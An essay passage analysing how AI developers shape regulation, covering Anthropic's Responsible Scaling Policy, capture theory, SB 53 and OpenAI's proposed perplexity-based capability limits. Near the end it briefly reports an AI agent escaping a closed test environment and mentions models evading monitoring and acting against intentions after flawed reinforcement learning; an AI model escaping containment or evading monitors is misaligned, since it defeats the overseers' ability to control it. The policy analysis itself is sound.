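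That reply answers the charge of fatalism, since Karnofsky was refusing to commit to a pause in advance and had not ruled one out, but it does not address the complaint about Anthropic's past. If the company's earlier statements made lawmakers less willing to act, then Anthropic helped cause some of what Karnofsky took as given in 2026. Neither side offered a measurement of that effect, which would be hard to separate from everything else lawmakers heard in those years. The complaint is strongest against long-range plans. A company deciding whether to release a model next month can reasonably treat Congress's willingness to act as fixed, but over three years the company's own public statements could affect it.

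Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, countered that people working on AI safety had put most of their effort into conditional commitments by companies and the tests to support them, and had neglected to make the case for slowing AI directly to policymakers. If so, the lack of political will is weak evidence of what direct persuasion could achieve. Habryka thought support for slowing AI was about as strong as he had expected in 2023, or a little stronger, citing California's SB 1047 and proposals in Congress to halt the construction of data centers.

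Karnofsky answered that he had seen roughly no appetite for slowing AI immediately, and more for rules based on tests and safeguards. SB 1047 is inconclusive evidence on this point. California's legislature passed the bill, so there was more political will than the governor's veto suggests. But the bill dealt with safety protocols, so it was closer to the kind of rule Karnofsky favored than to one that would slow development.

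Another commenter complained that the discussion had ignored money. Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic sold shares to the public, and so, in effect, did Karnofsky, who is married to the company's president. Their financial interest does not refute the argument, but it rests on estimates that outsiders can't easily check, such as how lawmakers would react to a pause and how long the evidence will stay ambiguous. An independent estimate of either would carry more weight.

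### Whether Anthropic should campaign harder

Williams and Freund's call for Anthropic to campaign harder is compatible with Karnofsky's view of the politics. If only strong regulation can solve the collective problem, campaigning for it is worth more to Anthropic than if there were another solution. Poor odds reduce that value, but a company with no alternative still has reason to try.

Williams and Freund also disagreed with Karnofsky about how outsiders would see a pause. They thought it would credibly signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to act on the collective problem. They argued that a Risk Report that called the risk unacceptable while defending the release of a model would not get the same reaction. They were less troubled by the loss of the commitment than some critics, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to keep it. Their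 overall opinion of version 3.0 improved as they studied it.

Under the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection, but it then had to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. In a comparable situation, version 3.0 requires the company only to report its advocacy. Anthropic thus loosened its promise to push for regulation in the same revision that stressed how much depends on collective action.

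Karnofsky gave a partial answer in earlier writing, where he argued that some victories would be harmful. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he worried about a temporary ban on large training runs that did not restrict other ways of improving AI. Once such a ban ended, progress could be much faster than if there had never been one, particularly if people concluded that its supporters had "cried wolf." He also feared rules with so many loopholes that they worked as an honor system. These are good reasons to be careful about which rules to support, but they do not show that Anthropic was campaigning hard enough for the rules it did support.

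A bolder answer is that version 3.0 is itself a campaign for outside oversight. In his post, Karnofsky agreed with the statement "We can't leave this up to the companies." When a reader asked what Anthropic was doing about that, another commenter pointed to version 3.0. The commenter argued that Anthropic was helping to create the conditions for regulation by publishing the risks of its models, setting out what the whole industry would have to do and recruiting outside reviewers. A further comment added to this list the company's political spending and its opposition to a moratorium on state AI laws.

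Some of the policy does have this purpose. The rules on outside review apply only at a very high level of capability, and Karnofsky explained that committing to them early shows potential reviewers there will be demand for their work. Anthropic also hopes its Risk Reports will contribute to better policy by publicizing the gaps between its own safeguards and its recommendations for the industry.

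The reader who had asked the question objected that an evaluator might warn that a model was too dangerous to release, but Anthropic would still make the decision. That is correct about version 3.0, though voluntary practices can become law, as safety frameworks did. However, lawmakers mostly required publication and procedure, which the leading companies had already adopted. Karnofsky wrote that regulation had not come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards, or a pause under certain conditions. The process he relied on had not yet produced the kind of rule that he thought one company could not replace.

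A commenter also challenged Karnofsky on that, citing the European Union's Code of Practice. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is closer to a conditional pause than he allowed, and it suggests that his description fits American politics better than European politics. But signing is voluntary, and the company is the first to judge what is acceptable.

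### A change in the politics

The political environment that Karnofsky had taken as given began to shift within months. Later in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable and that policymakers were "unusually open to forward-looking actions." His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that revealed serious risks to cybersecurity. Amodei now wanted the government to be able to block the release of dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. He was campaigning for this, so he had a motive to describe policymakers as receptive, but the introduction of the FRONTIER Act in July supports his description.

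Karnofsky's argument holds up fairly well here. New evidence of danger changed the politics without a unilateral pause, and Anthropic already had recommendations to offer. But few planners would have expected that particular evidence. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 had dropped the earlier policy's references to cyber operations, so the risk that did most to persuade lawmakers was missing from the policy's list. A company that prepares for several political outcomes has less need to guess which danger will matter.

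The same episode weakens the claim that such events are outside a developer's control, because the model was Anthropic's own. The grey zone also depended on the type of risk. The evidence became persuasive quickly for cybersecurity, but Amodei still wrote only that the risks from biological weapons "may soon follow."

Amodei's essay also supports the objection that political will is partly the developers' responsibility. He explained that Anthropic and other safety advocates had concentrated on modest measures, such as transparency laws, because these "felt like all that was possible." If lawmakers judge what is feasible partly by what developers request, as Karnofsky's own account of policymakers suggests, a low estimate of political will can be partly self-fulfilling. Treating political will as fixed is therefore sound when a company is deciding how to operate under weak laws, but much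 less so when deciding which laws to request.

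## The view that the outside-force framing hides influence

Critics such as aysja blamed Anthropic for helping to create the politics that its policy took as given. The same complaint can apply to any developer. If AI companies help to keep regulation weak, a document that presents weak regulation as an outside force misleads readers about why the rules are weak and who could strengthen them. This can happen without anyone lying, because a company may leave out its own part for innocent reasons and readers will still miss it. The view draws on half a century of research into regulatory capture and on newer studies of AI companies.

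### How industries shape their own rules

The economist George Stigler gave capture theory its classic form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit," a line that Dickinson (2026) quotes in *Law Proofing the Future*, a case against new technology laws. Companies want favors from government that they can't secure alone, such as fixed prices or barriers to newcomers, and politicians want votes and money. A rule that adds a dollar to every household's bills may be worth millions to each of five companies, so only the companies organize. Stigler tested the idea on American states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s, for example. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railroads mostly carried goods too far for trucks to compete.

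The law professor Wendy Wagner described a different route to influence in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). Courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important public comment on it. Companies face few limits on how much they can submit, so they have good reason to send thousands of pages of technical material. Officials spend their time answering it, and public-interest groups with few staff give up trying to keep pace, so the agency ends up talking mostly to the industry even though anyone may take part.

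Capture can also happen without any pressure. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the law professor James Kwak argued that financial regulators had come to share the industry's outlook before the 2008 crisis because they identified with bankers, looked up to them and moved in the same circles. Such officials may sincerely believe that they are serving the public, and a lobbying register would not record these influences on them.

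In the volume's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter distinguish two degrees of capture. Strong capture produces regulation that does the public more harm than good. Under weak capture, special interests make regulation less useful than it could be, but it is still better than no regulation. They think most regulatory systems, perhaps all, suffer from some undue influence, but suspect strong capture is far less common. Suppose a safety law would have prevented ten serious accidents a year as first drafted, but prevents six after the industry's amendments. This is weak capture, because repealing the law would still mean six more accidents a year. A law that prevented no accidents and only shut out new companies would be strong capture.

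### How a document can hide influence

A document can describe a change in regulation without identifying who brought it about, as in "Regulation may change in ways that harm our business." When Anthropic announced its February 2026 policy, it described governments turning toward competitiveness and growth without naming anyone who had argued for this shift. AI companies were among those who had. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Anthropic's March 2025 submission to the White House, which supported the effort to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance" in AI. Anthropic also urged the government to build up its ability to test powerful models, so it wasn't opposing all oversight. But a reader of the 2026 description could think the shift happened without anyone pushing for it.

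The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a related complaint in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. It objects to descriptions of AI that give the technology its own "agency and momentum," because they make its present course look inevitable and obscure the role of the people who chose it.

Evidence of lobbying can also appear in a different document from the forecast. Abiri recounts that in March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House that state AI laws could burden companies and harm national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. The next month OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, with the clause on relaxing safeguards when a competitor lacks them. Someone who read only the framework would not learn that OpenAI had just argued against state laws, some of which might have bound such a competitor. Nobody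 expects a safety framework to list every letter a company sends to officials, but few readers will compare the two documents.

More seriously, a company might oppose regulation and later cite the lack of it as a reason to loosen a promise. Showing this requires evidence that the company opposed a rule, that its opposition helped to defeat or weaken the rule, and that the rule covered what the company had promised.

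Anthropic fits this pattern only in part. It opposed the first version of SB 1047, and in 2026 it cited the poor prospects for regulation as one reason for dropping its commitment to pause. But in August 2024 Amodei told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Newsom vetoed it anyway. The bill would have covered only part of the abandoned commitment, because it would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe but not from training them. OpenAI would fit the pattern better if it helped to defeat a state law on safeguards and then relaxed its own safeguards because a competitor had none.

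### What researchers have found in AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked people who follow AI policy closely how companies influence it. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four interviews were with Europeans. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed the interviewees a list of channels of influence, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

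| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meet and lobby policymakers | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers or otherwise sway their work | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' regard for executives and engineers | 7 |
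| Media capture | Influence news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, hospitality or prestige | 4 |
| Information overload | Send officials more than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay or disrupt the making of rules and standards | 1 |

The counts show in how many interviews a channel was considered important, but they don't measure how much it changed any law. The list may also have prompted some of the answers.

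The results only partly match the older theories. Stigler expected companies to seek rules that keep out competitors, but most interviewees feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed the use of AI policy against competitors. One thought that legal barriers to entry hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Information overload, which is close to Wagner's mechanism, came up once, in connection with industry comments on a voluntary federal guide to managing AI risk. It may have come up so rarely because, in early 2024, there was no binding federal rule on general-purpose AI for companies to flood with comments. Wagner's mechanism could become more important once New York's new office starts writing rules.

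As for Kwak's theory, no interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry as they had with banks, but seven worried about status. One described executives who dismissed outside experts as out of date and told policymakers that anyone who really understood AI would not fear it.

Wei and colleagues also point to press reports that many companies support AI regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. If so, even the full published record would give an incomplete picture. Still, most of the interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy, and the researchers cautioned against saying so while the debate continued. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), by contrast, argue in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that AI companies' control of regulation and of the story around it threatens the rule of law.

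Some of the interviewees worried that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's were setting the agenda for regulation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, develop that worry into a theory, building on legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 work on file-sharing software. Wu pointed out that a company can reduce a law's burden by avoiding the law or getting it changed. A developer might avoid privacy law, for example, by training its model on computer-generated data and arguing that the law covers only data about real people. Wu had mainly lobbying in mind as the way to change a law. Yew and Judge argue that technical safety work can serve that purpose too, and they call this "regulatory backburning," after the practice of fighting a wildfire with a controlled one.

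Proponents of this view mainly point to the testing of models for dangerous abilities. Developers describe these tests as rigorous in their safety frameworks, but call the same science "nascent" when governments propose binding rules. OpenAI did this in a 2023 submission to the US government. Amodei did it in a 2024 letter about SB 1047, where he gave the state of the science as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." Further research then makes the voluntary promises more credible while binding rules are delayed.

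But both descriptions can be accurate. A test may be good enough to tell a company when to take precautions and still too crude to write into a statute that will stay in force for years. Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety work is useless. Their evidence is mostly what companies wrote, so it shows that developers made the argument but not that it swayed any lawmaker. In 2021, for instance, Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final Act exempts some of it, but many others had asked for the same thing. Voluntary frameworks also did not prevent legislation in California, New York or Illinois.

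Abiri examines a different argument, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice." On this view, a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, because every month of extra speed does more for national security than oversight could. The argument makes regulation seem like the decision of foreign rivals, so if China sets the pace, no American company seems responsible for the missing rules. In their 2025 submissions, OpenAI wrote of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030," and Google described a "global AI competition" that policy decisions would settle. Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that companies regularly make this case to policymakers in person.

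Abiri's own material shows that the argument came from politicians as well as companies. President Trump, Vice President Vance and Senator Ted Cruz all used it, and China's leaders have their own version. Some of the statements he counts as race rhetoric also accompanied requests for regulation. In 2023, for example, Amodei told a Senate hearing that pausing American AI development would only hand power to adversaries, but in the same testimony he asked for mandatory testing and auditing.

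### An argument against a central regulator

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, accepts that companies shape the rules but does not want a stronger regulator. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he expects regulators in a complex technical field to defer to the companies they oversee, often without any corruption. He worries even more about others who stand to lose business to AI, including lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies. A single agency with broad powers would give them one place to lobby for rules that hold AI back, such as a requirement that a licensed professional check its work.

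Ball would instead have a legislature create a commission to license several private bodies. A developer could choose one of these, meet its safety and security standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by someone's misuse of a model could not sue the developer for damages, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball expects competition among the bodies to keep costs down and produce better methods of oversight. Competition could also lead developers to choose the most lenient body. As a safeguard, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent body's license, which would immediately end legal protection for every developer under it.

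That penalty gives developers a reason to avoid a lax body, but it may be too harsh to use. If three of the largest developers shared a body, revoking its license would expose all three to lawsuits over one company's failure, and all three would lobby the commission not to revoke it. Ball calls the penalty a blunt instrument. He concedes that independence will be hard to secure because the private bodies would need to hire people from AI companies, and he suggests limiting the number of such hires and making them sell their shares. Yew and Judge, writing about voluntary testing, recall the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated. Ball's plan would give companies several smaller bodies to influence instead of one large one, which might help, although the commission above them would still be a single target. Ball discloses that one of his main sources is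 a paper co-written by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

Dickinson goes further than Ball and would leave AI mostly to the general law on harm, contracts and crime, partly because he expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape any rules meant to constrain them. To justify having no regulator, an argument from capture has to show that the capture would be strong, since weak capture is only a reason to improve the regulator. An article in ProMarket, the publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, also concludes that capture alone rarely justifies dismantling a system of regulation.

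### Whether anyone could disprove the charge

A developer might reasonably complain that critics can accuse it of self-interest whatever position it takes. They can say that it wants to shut out competitors if it supports a rule, or to escape oversight if it opposes the rule. An accusation that can be made either way is not evidence about the company. Industry can also abuse the accusation by calling a proposed rule a case of capture in order to stop it, which a LessWrong post calls *reverse regulatory capture*.

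Carpenter and Moss propose a standard of proof for charges of regulatory capture. The accuser must set out a view of the public interest that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted. The accuser must also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

The federal government's turn away from AI safety in early 2025 is a useful test of this view. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, including competitiveness and innovation as well as preventing harm, so someone who put competitiveness first could count the turn as a gain. A critic who counts it as a loss would have to defend a different ranking. Policy did move toward what several developers wanted, but the critic's case fails on causation. Most of the company statements that Abiri quotes come from submissions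 in March 2025, two months after Trump revoked his predecessor's order, and no company asks for its repeal in the earlier ones. Private lobbying before the election might have contributed, but the critic would have to produce evidence of it.

According to the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Carpenter and Moss concede in a footnote that probably no case meets such a strict standard without controversy. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, came closest in the early 1970s. Cultural capture is especially hard to prove, because officials who have absorbed an industry's outlook may do what it wants even if no one in the industry planned it. A company therefore cannot treat the lack of proof as evidence of its innocence.

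The narrower charge, that a document hides influence, is easier to test because an accuser doesn't have to show harm to the public, only that the company tried to change a rule and left this out of its account of the rule. The charge fails against Anthropic's prospectus for the rules that the company campaigned for, but it is stronger on SB 1047, because the passages that Lansing reproduces omit the company's early opposition. A developer could answer the charge by publishing the amendments it had requested alongside its forecast.

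## The view that companies should shape rules and say so

Some people think lawmakers can't write good AI rules without help from the developers who build the models. In their view, developers should give that help, and the public should be able to see what they asked for. A company that published the amendments it requested would be admitting to influence, but they think it would have no reason to apologize.

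In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) says that developers can change the risk of disaster from AI, partly by arguing for suitable rules. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. On its *Policy* page, Anthropic names measures it has advocated, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and argues that the industry should not govern AI alone.

### Lobbying as help

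The first argument for this view is that developers know things legislators don't. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to pick out the most advanced ones. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less computing than this to train, often far less. People outside the company had tended to overestimate the amount, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's disclosures. Some of the models may still be above the threshold, because SB 53 also counts the computing used to refine a model after its first round of training. But legislators could hardly have learned from public sources that the threshold might miss many of the models they wanted to cover.

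Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff described how such knowledge enters legislation in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006). They sought to explain why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if they aim to buy votes or change minds. In their model, legislators care about several issues but lack the time and staff to pursue them all. Lobbyists help their allies do more on a shared issue by supplying research, drafting and political intelligence.

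Suppose a legislator's staff splits 100 hours between two bills, with 60 for housing and 40 for AI safety. A company offers to match each hour the staff spends on the AI bill with an hour of its own work, so the staff's 40 hours now produce 80 hours of work. Because each staff hour on the AI bill now goes twice as far, the staff may also move ten hours over from housing, which would bring the AI total to 100. The AI bill would then get two and a half times as much work as before, even though the legislator's opinions haven't changed.

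This account of lobbying is more flattering than Stigler's, but Hall and Deardorff did not think lobbying harmless. Only groups with money can subsidize their allies, so some causes advance faster than others even if every legislator acts in good faith. A group that helps draft a bill also gains some say over its wording. A legislator who wants an AI safety law may accept a company's version because her staff have no time to write another.

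Companies can also help by trying out a rule on themselves, which Karnofsky named as an original goal of policies like Anthropic's. A recent trial involves embedded evaluators, outside experts with ongoing access to a developer much like that of its employees. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to this in September without waiting for competitors, and called on governments to require it of those competitors too. He cited the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. If the evaluators need records that the company won't release, for example, lawmakers can learn this before they write the requirement into law.

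Amodei thinks good practices also spread without legislation. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. He gives no figures and has an obvious interest in the story. Outsiders could test it by checking when other developers adopted each practice.

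### Disclosure and alignment

The argument that companies should be open about their influence has a parallel in research on corporate responsibility. In *CSR Needs CPR* (2018), the economist Thomas Lyon and twelve co-authors argued that voluntary environmental measures by companies could not replace public rules, and that such rules were more likely to pass with business support. Yet the agencies that rated companies on sustainability mostly ignored their political activity. A company could earn a good rating for cutting its emissions while it paid a trade association to fight a climate law.

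Lyon and his co-authors wanted companies to disclose their political activity, and raters to judge whether it matched the companies' stated aims. They called this corporate political responsibility. A developer could disclose that it opposed the kind of rule its safety team recommended, and its political activity would still not match its stated aims.

OpenAI has faced a complaint that its executives' political activity doesn't match its policy proposals. In April 2026 it published proposals for the arrival of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that the document was a real improvement on earlier ones, and he praised its ideas on auditing and incident reporting. But he also pointed to OpenAI executives' part in Leading the Future, a political action committee that promotes policies friendly to the AI industry.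 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to the committee. Because his donations aren't the company's, OpenAI could disclose all of its own political spending without mentioning them. A useful standard for alignment between a company's stated policies and its political activity would therefore have to cover senior executives too.

Anthropic's record on disclosure is patchy as well. Its policy page omits its early opposition to SB 1047. The public saw the company's draft of a federal AI bill only because someone leaked it, about a month after Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down. Although companies often circulate drafts privately, and legislators may speak more freely that way, Anthropic was asking the public to trust it because of its policy positions. Hashim's criticisms of the draft also concerned details that a general statement of policy would not reveal.

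### Raising rivals' costs

Companies that openly shape rules still face the suspicion that they support ones that hurt their rivals more than themselves. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure burdens its competitors enough. For instance, an industry-wide wage increase hurts companies that rely on labor more than those that rely on machines.

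The same can happen with a safety rule. Suppose a rule costs every developer $30 million a year. That is 0.3% of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion, but 30% for one that takes in $100 million, which may have to close. If the small developer's customers then switch to the large one and add $50 million to its profit, the large developer comes out $20 million ahead. It could still truthfully tell a legislative committee that the rule would cost it $30 million, without mentioning the gain.

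Good motives don't settle the matter either. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that Baptists supported laws against selling liquor on Sundays for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they closed legal competitors for the day. Politicians could please both groups while citing only the moral reasons. At an AI developer, the same person may sincerely fear the technology and also stand to gain from rules that slow competitors.

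A rule can still be good when some of its supporters profit from it. The chemical company DuPont, which was well placed to sell substitutes, supported international limits on the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the limits worked. The public can therefore use a company's motives to decide how far to trust its advice, but it needs to assess the rule itself separately.

Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, but they can look at the provisions it supports. Support is good evidence of sincerity if the provision binds the company itself, adds to its costs and doesn't burden its competitors more. The first condition rules out proposals that apply only to others. The second rules out duties to do what the company already does, since it gives up nothing by supporting them. The third rules out the case Salop and Scheffman describe, in which a company's costs rise but its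 rivals' costs rise more.

The test works only on provisions specific enough to burden a company, and a company can still cheat by supporting a severe bill it knows will never pass. Support is therefore more convincing when a bill is close to a vote, or when the company adopts the measure before it is required to.

### The revenue exemption in SB 53

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and of harming startups. Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He wrote that Anthropic had supported the exemption to protect startups and had "proposed an early version of it."

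Amodei somewhat overstated the exemption. A company below the line that trains a model above the computing threshold doesn't have to publish a safety framework, but it must still publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents.

The law's full duties were bound to apply to Anthropic, whose annualized revenue had just grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. The clause relieves small rivals of duties that Anthropic has to meet, so it doesn't raise their costs. A company trying to crush startups through regulation would have asked for the opposite, so the evidence on this provision is against Sacks.

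SB 53 required little new from Anthropic, however. The company already published a safety framework and the results of tests on its models. The law added fines of up to $1 million per violation, but that was a little more than an hour's revenue for Anthropic at the time. Its support for the law is thus weak evidence that it would accept one that was expensive to comply with.

The exemption also matters to fewer companies than Amodei's defense suggests. He said that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers and that harming them would make no sense. But most of those startups build products on other companies' models and would never reach 10^26 operations. SB 1047 used the same figure and paired it with a training cost of more than $100 million. The exemption mainly helps a few well-funded companies that can afford such training but don't yet earn much.

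Those companies are potential competitors of Anthropic, so its support for exempting them is to its credit. It is less clear whether the exemption benefits the public, because it could weaken the law. A model's danger doesn't depend on its maker's sales, and a company with low sales could raise billions from investors and train a very capable model without being required to have a safety framework.

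In a reply to critics about three weeks after the governor signed the bill, Amodei acknowledged Anthropic's part in shaping it. That is more than most companies disclose. But he did not include the wording Anthropic had proposed, and by then nobody could use the information in the debate over the bill.

### Limits on how capable AI may become

OpenAI and Anthropic argued more openly in late 2026, over a rule that no legislature had yet taken up. The argument began on November 22, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on common limits to their models' progress. On November 30 Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits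 on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

They suggested perplexity as a measure. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it gives each correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss. The measurement comes after pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, and before reinforcement learning, in which it practices tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

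Pachocki expected further transformative abilities once the logarithm fell to about 0.68 to 0.7. He wanted developers to pause at an agreed point until they reached a definite safety milestone, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures, which developers rarely share. But he thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, beginning with its blindness to reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives the figures he used, all for OpenAI models:

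| Model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1's | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5's | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that developers could avoid the limit by changing their training methods so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. A cap on pretraining would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, where he saw a greater risk that models would learn to act against people's intentions. Anthropic had evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises had contributed to recent incidents. It added that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica,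 2026).

Anyone drafting a law on the subject now has data that only the companies had before, and an expert's objections to the obvious way of using it. This is a strong example of what companies can offer when they influence rules openly.

OpenAI's proposal does less well on the test. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too dismissive of a first step, but the proposal does not bind any company, including OpenAI, until someone sets a number for the limit.

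OpenAI did put itself at some competitive disadvantage. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores would show competitors where the company stood, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agreed that this was a real disadvantage. Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost," after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. These disadvantages make the company's concern more believable, but they came from disclosure and an accident, so they don't show whether OpenAI would accept an expensive limit.

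Whether the limit would spare OpenAI depends on how loss is measured. Davidmanheim (2026) observed in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens, its loss per token is 1.2. If the other divides it into 150, its loss per token is 0.8, so it looks much closer to the limit, even though the two should reach it together. If the rule were carelessly based on loss per token, Anthropic would have to stop first. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, and Pachocki had proposed using other measurements besides perplexity.

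A cap based on loss would also have suited OpenAI in the past. Mowshowitz reads the figures as showing that its pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all its progress came from later stages of training, which such a cap would not have restricted. Pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so a cap set now could restrict OpenAI much more.

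Kaplan had an interest in the outcome too, because Anthropic might have been the first to reach a badly designed limit. But his main objection holds however one counts tokens, and his alternatives don't obviously favor his employer. He would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November scored well above the company's best public model on overall capability. A limit on that measure could stop Anthropic early, depending on where it was set.

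A limit that slows every developer equally can still favor the leader, because it preserves the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a related objection to Amodei's September essay, arguing that Anthropic was winning the race and that the industry should not be left to regulate itself. Amodei himself said one merit of coordination was that developers could do more safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." This makes agreement easier to reach, but it also means that a developer's support for a coordinated slowdown is poor evidence that it would give up commercial advantage for safety.

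Requiring embedded evaluators passes the test more convincingly. Anthropic accepted them before its competitors had to, and in the meantime it bears the expense and the risk of embarrassing findings. A law requiring other developers to accept them too would end that disadvantage, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to campaign for one. But the law would not exempt Anthropic from anything its competitors had to do.

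## What studies find about how far business lobbying changes rules

Whether a developer should include its own lobbying in a forecast of AI regulation depends partly on how much lobbying changes the rules. Karnofsky's defense assumes that one company can do little about political will. Critics who think developers' documents hide influence assume that this influence is substantial. The case for shaping rules openly also depends on developers having real influence, since disclosing it would otherwise tell the public little. Most of the evidence is about American companies outside AI. Some of it concerns whether a rule passes, and some concerns what the rule contains.

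### Why influence is hard to measure

Companies lobby most on rules that already threaten them, so simply comparing rules with and without lobbying is misleading. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, collected 538 energy proposals from the US Congress of 2007–2008. The major energy companies and trade associations did not lobby on 78 of them, and none of those became law. Of the 68 on which only opponents lobbied, 4.4% became law, probably because opponents spent their money on proposals that had a chance of passing, not because their lobbying helped.

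Researchers can also miss early influence, because a legislator who drops a plan to license AI models after a company objects may leave no bill, vote or public comment to study. Kang took the proposals before Congress as given, and warned that the mere presence of interest groups in Washington may keep some policies from being proposed there. Studies of current disputes can also miss past successes, since a company that won a favorable law years ago may now lobby only to keep it.

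### Whether a rule passes

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) examined a random sample of issues rather than the high-profile lobbying battles that journalists and scholars tend to study. The team drew organizations from lobbying reports, giving the most active ones the best chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each which federal issue he or she had worked on most recently. The answers yielded 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing facilities. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002. They grouped the participants into 214 "sides," each wanting a particular outcome, and followed every issue for about four years.

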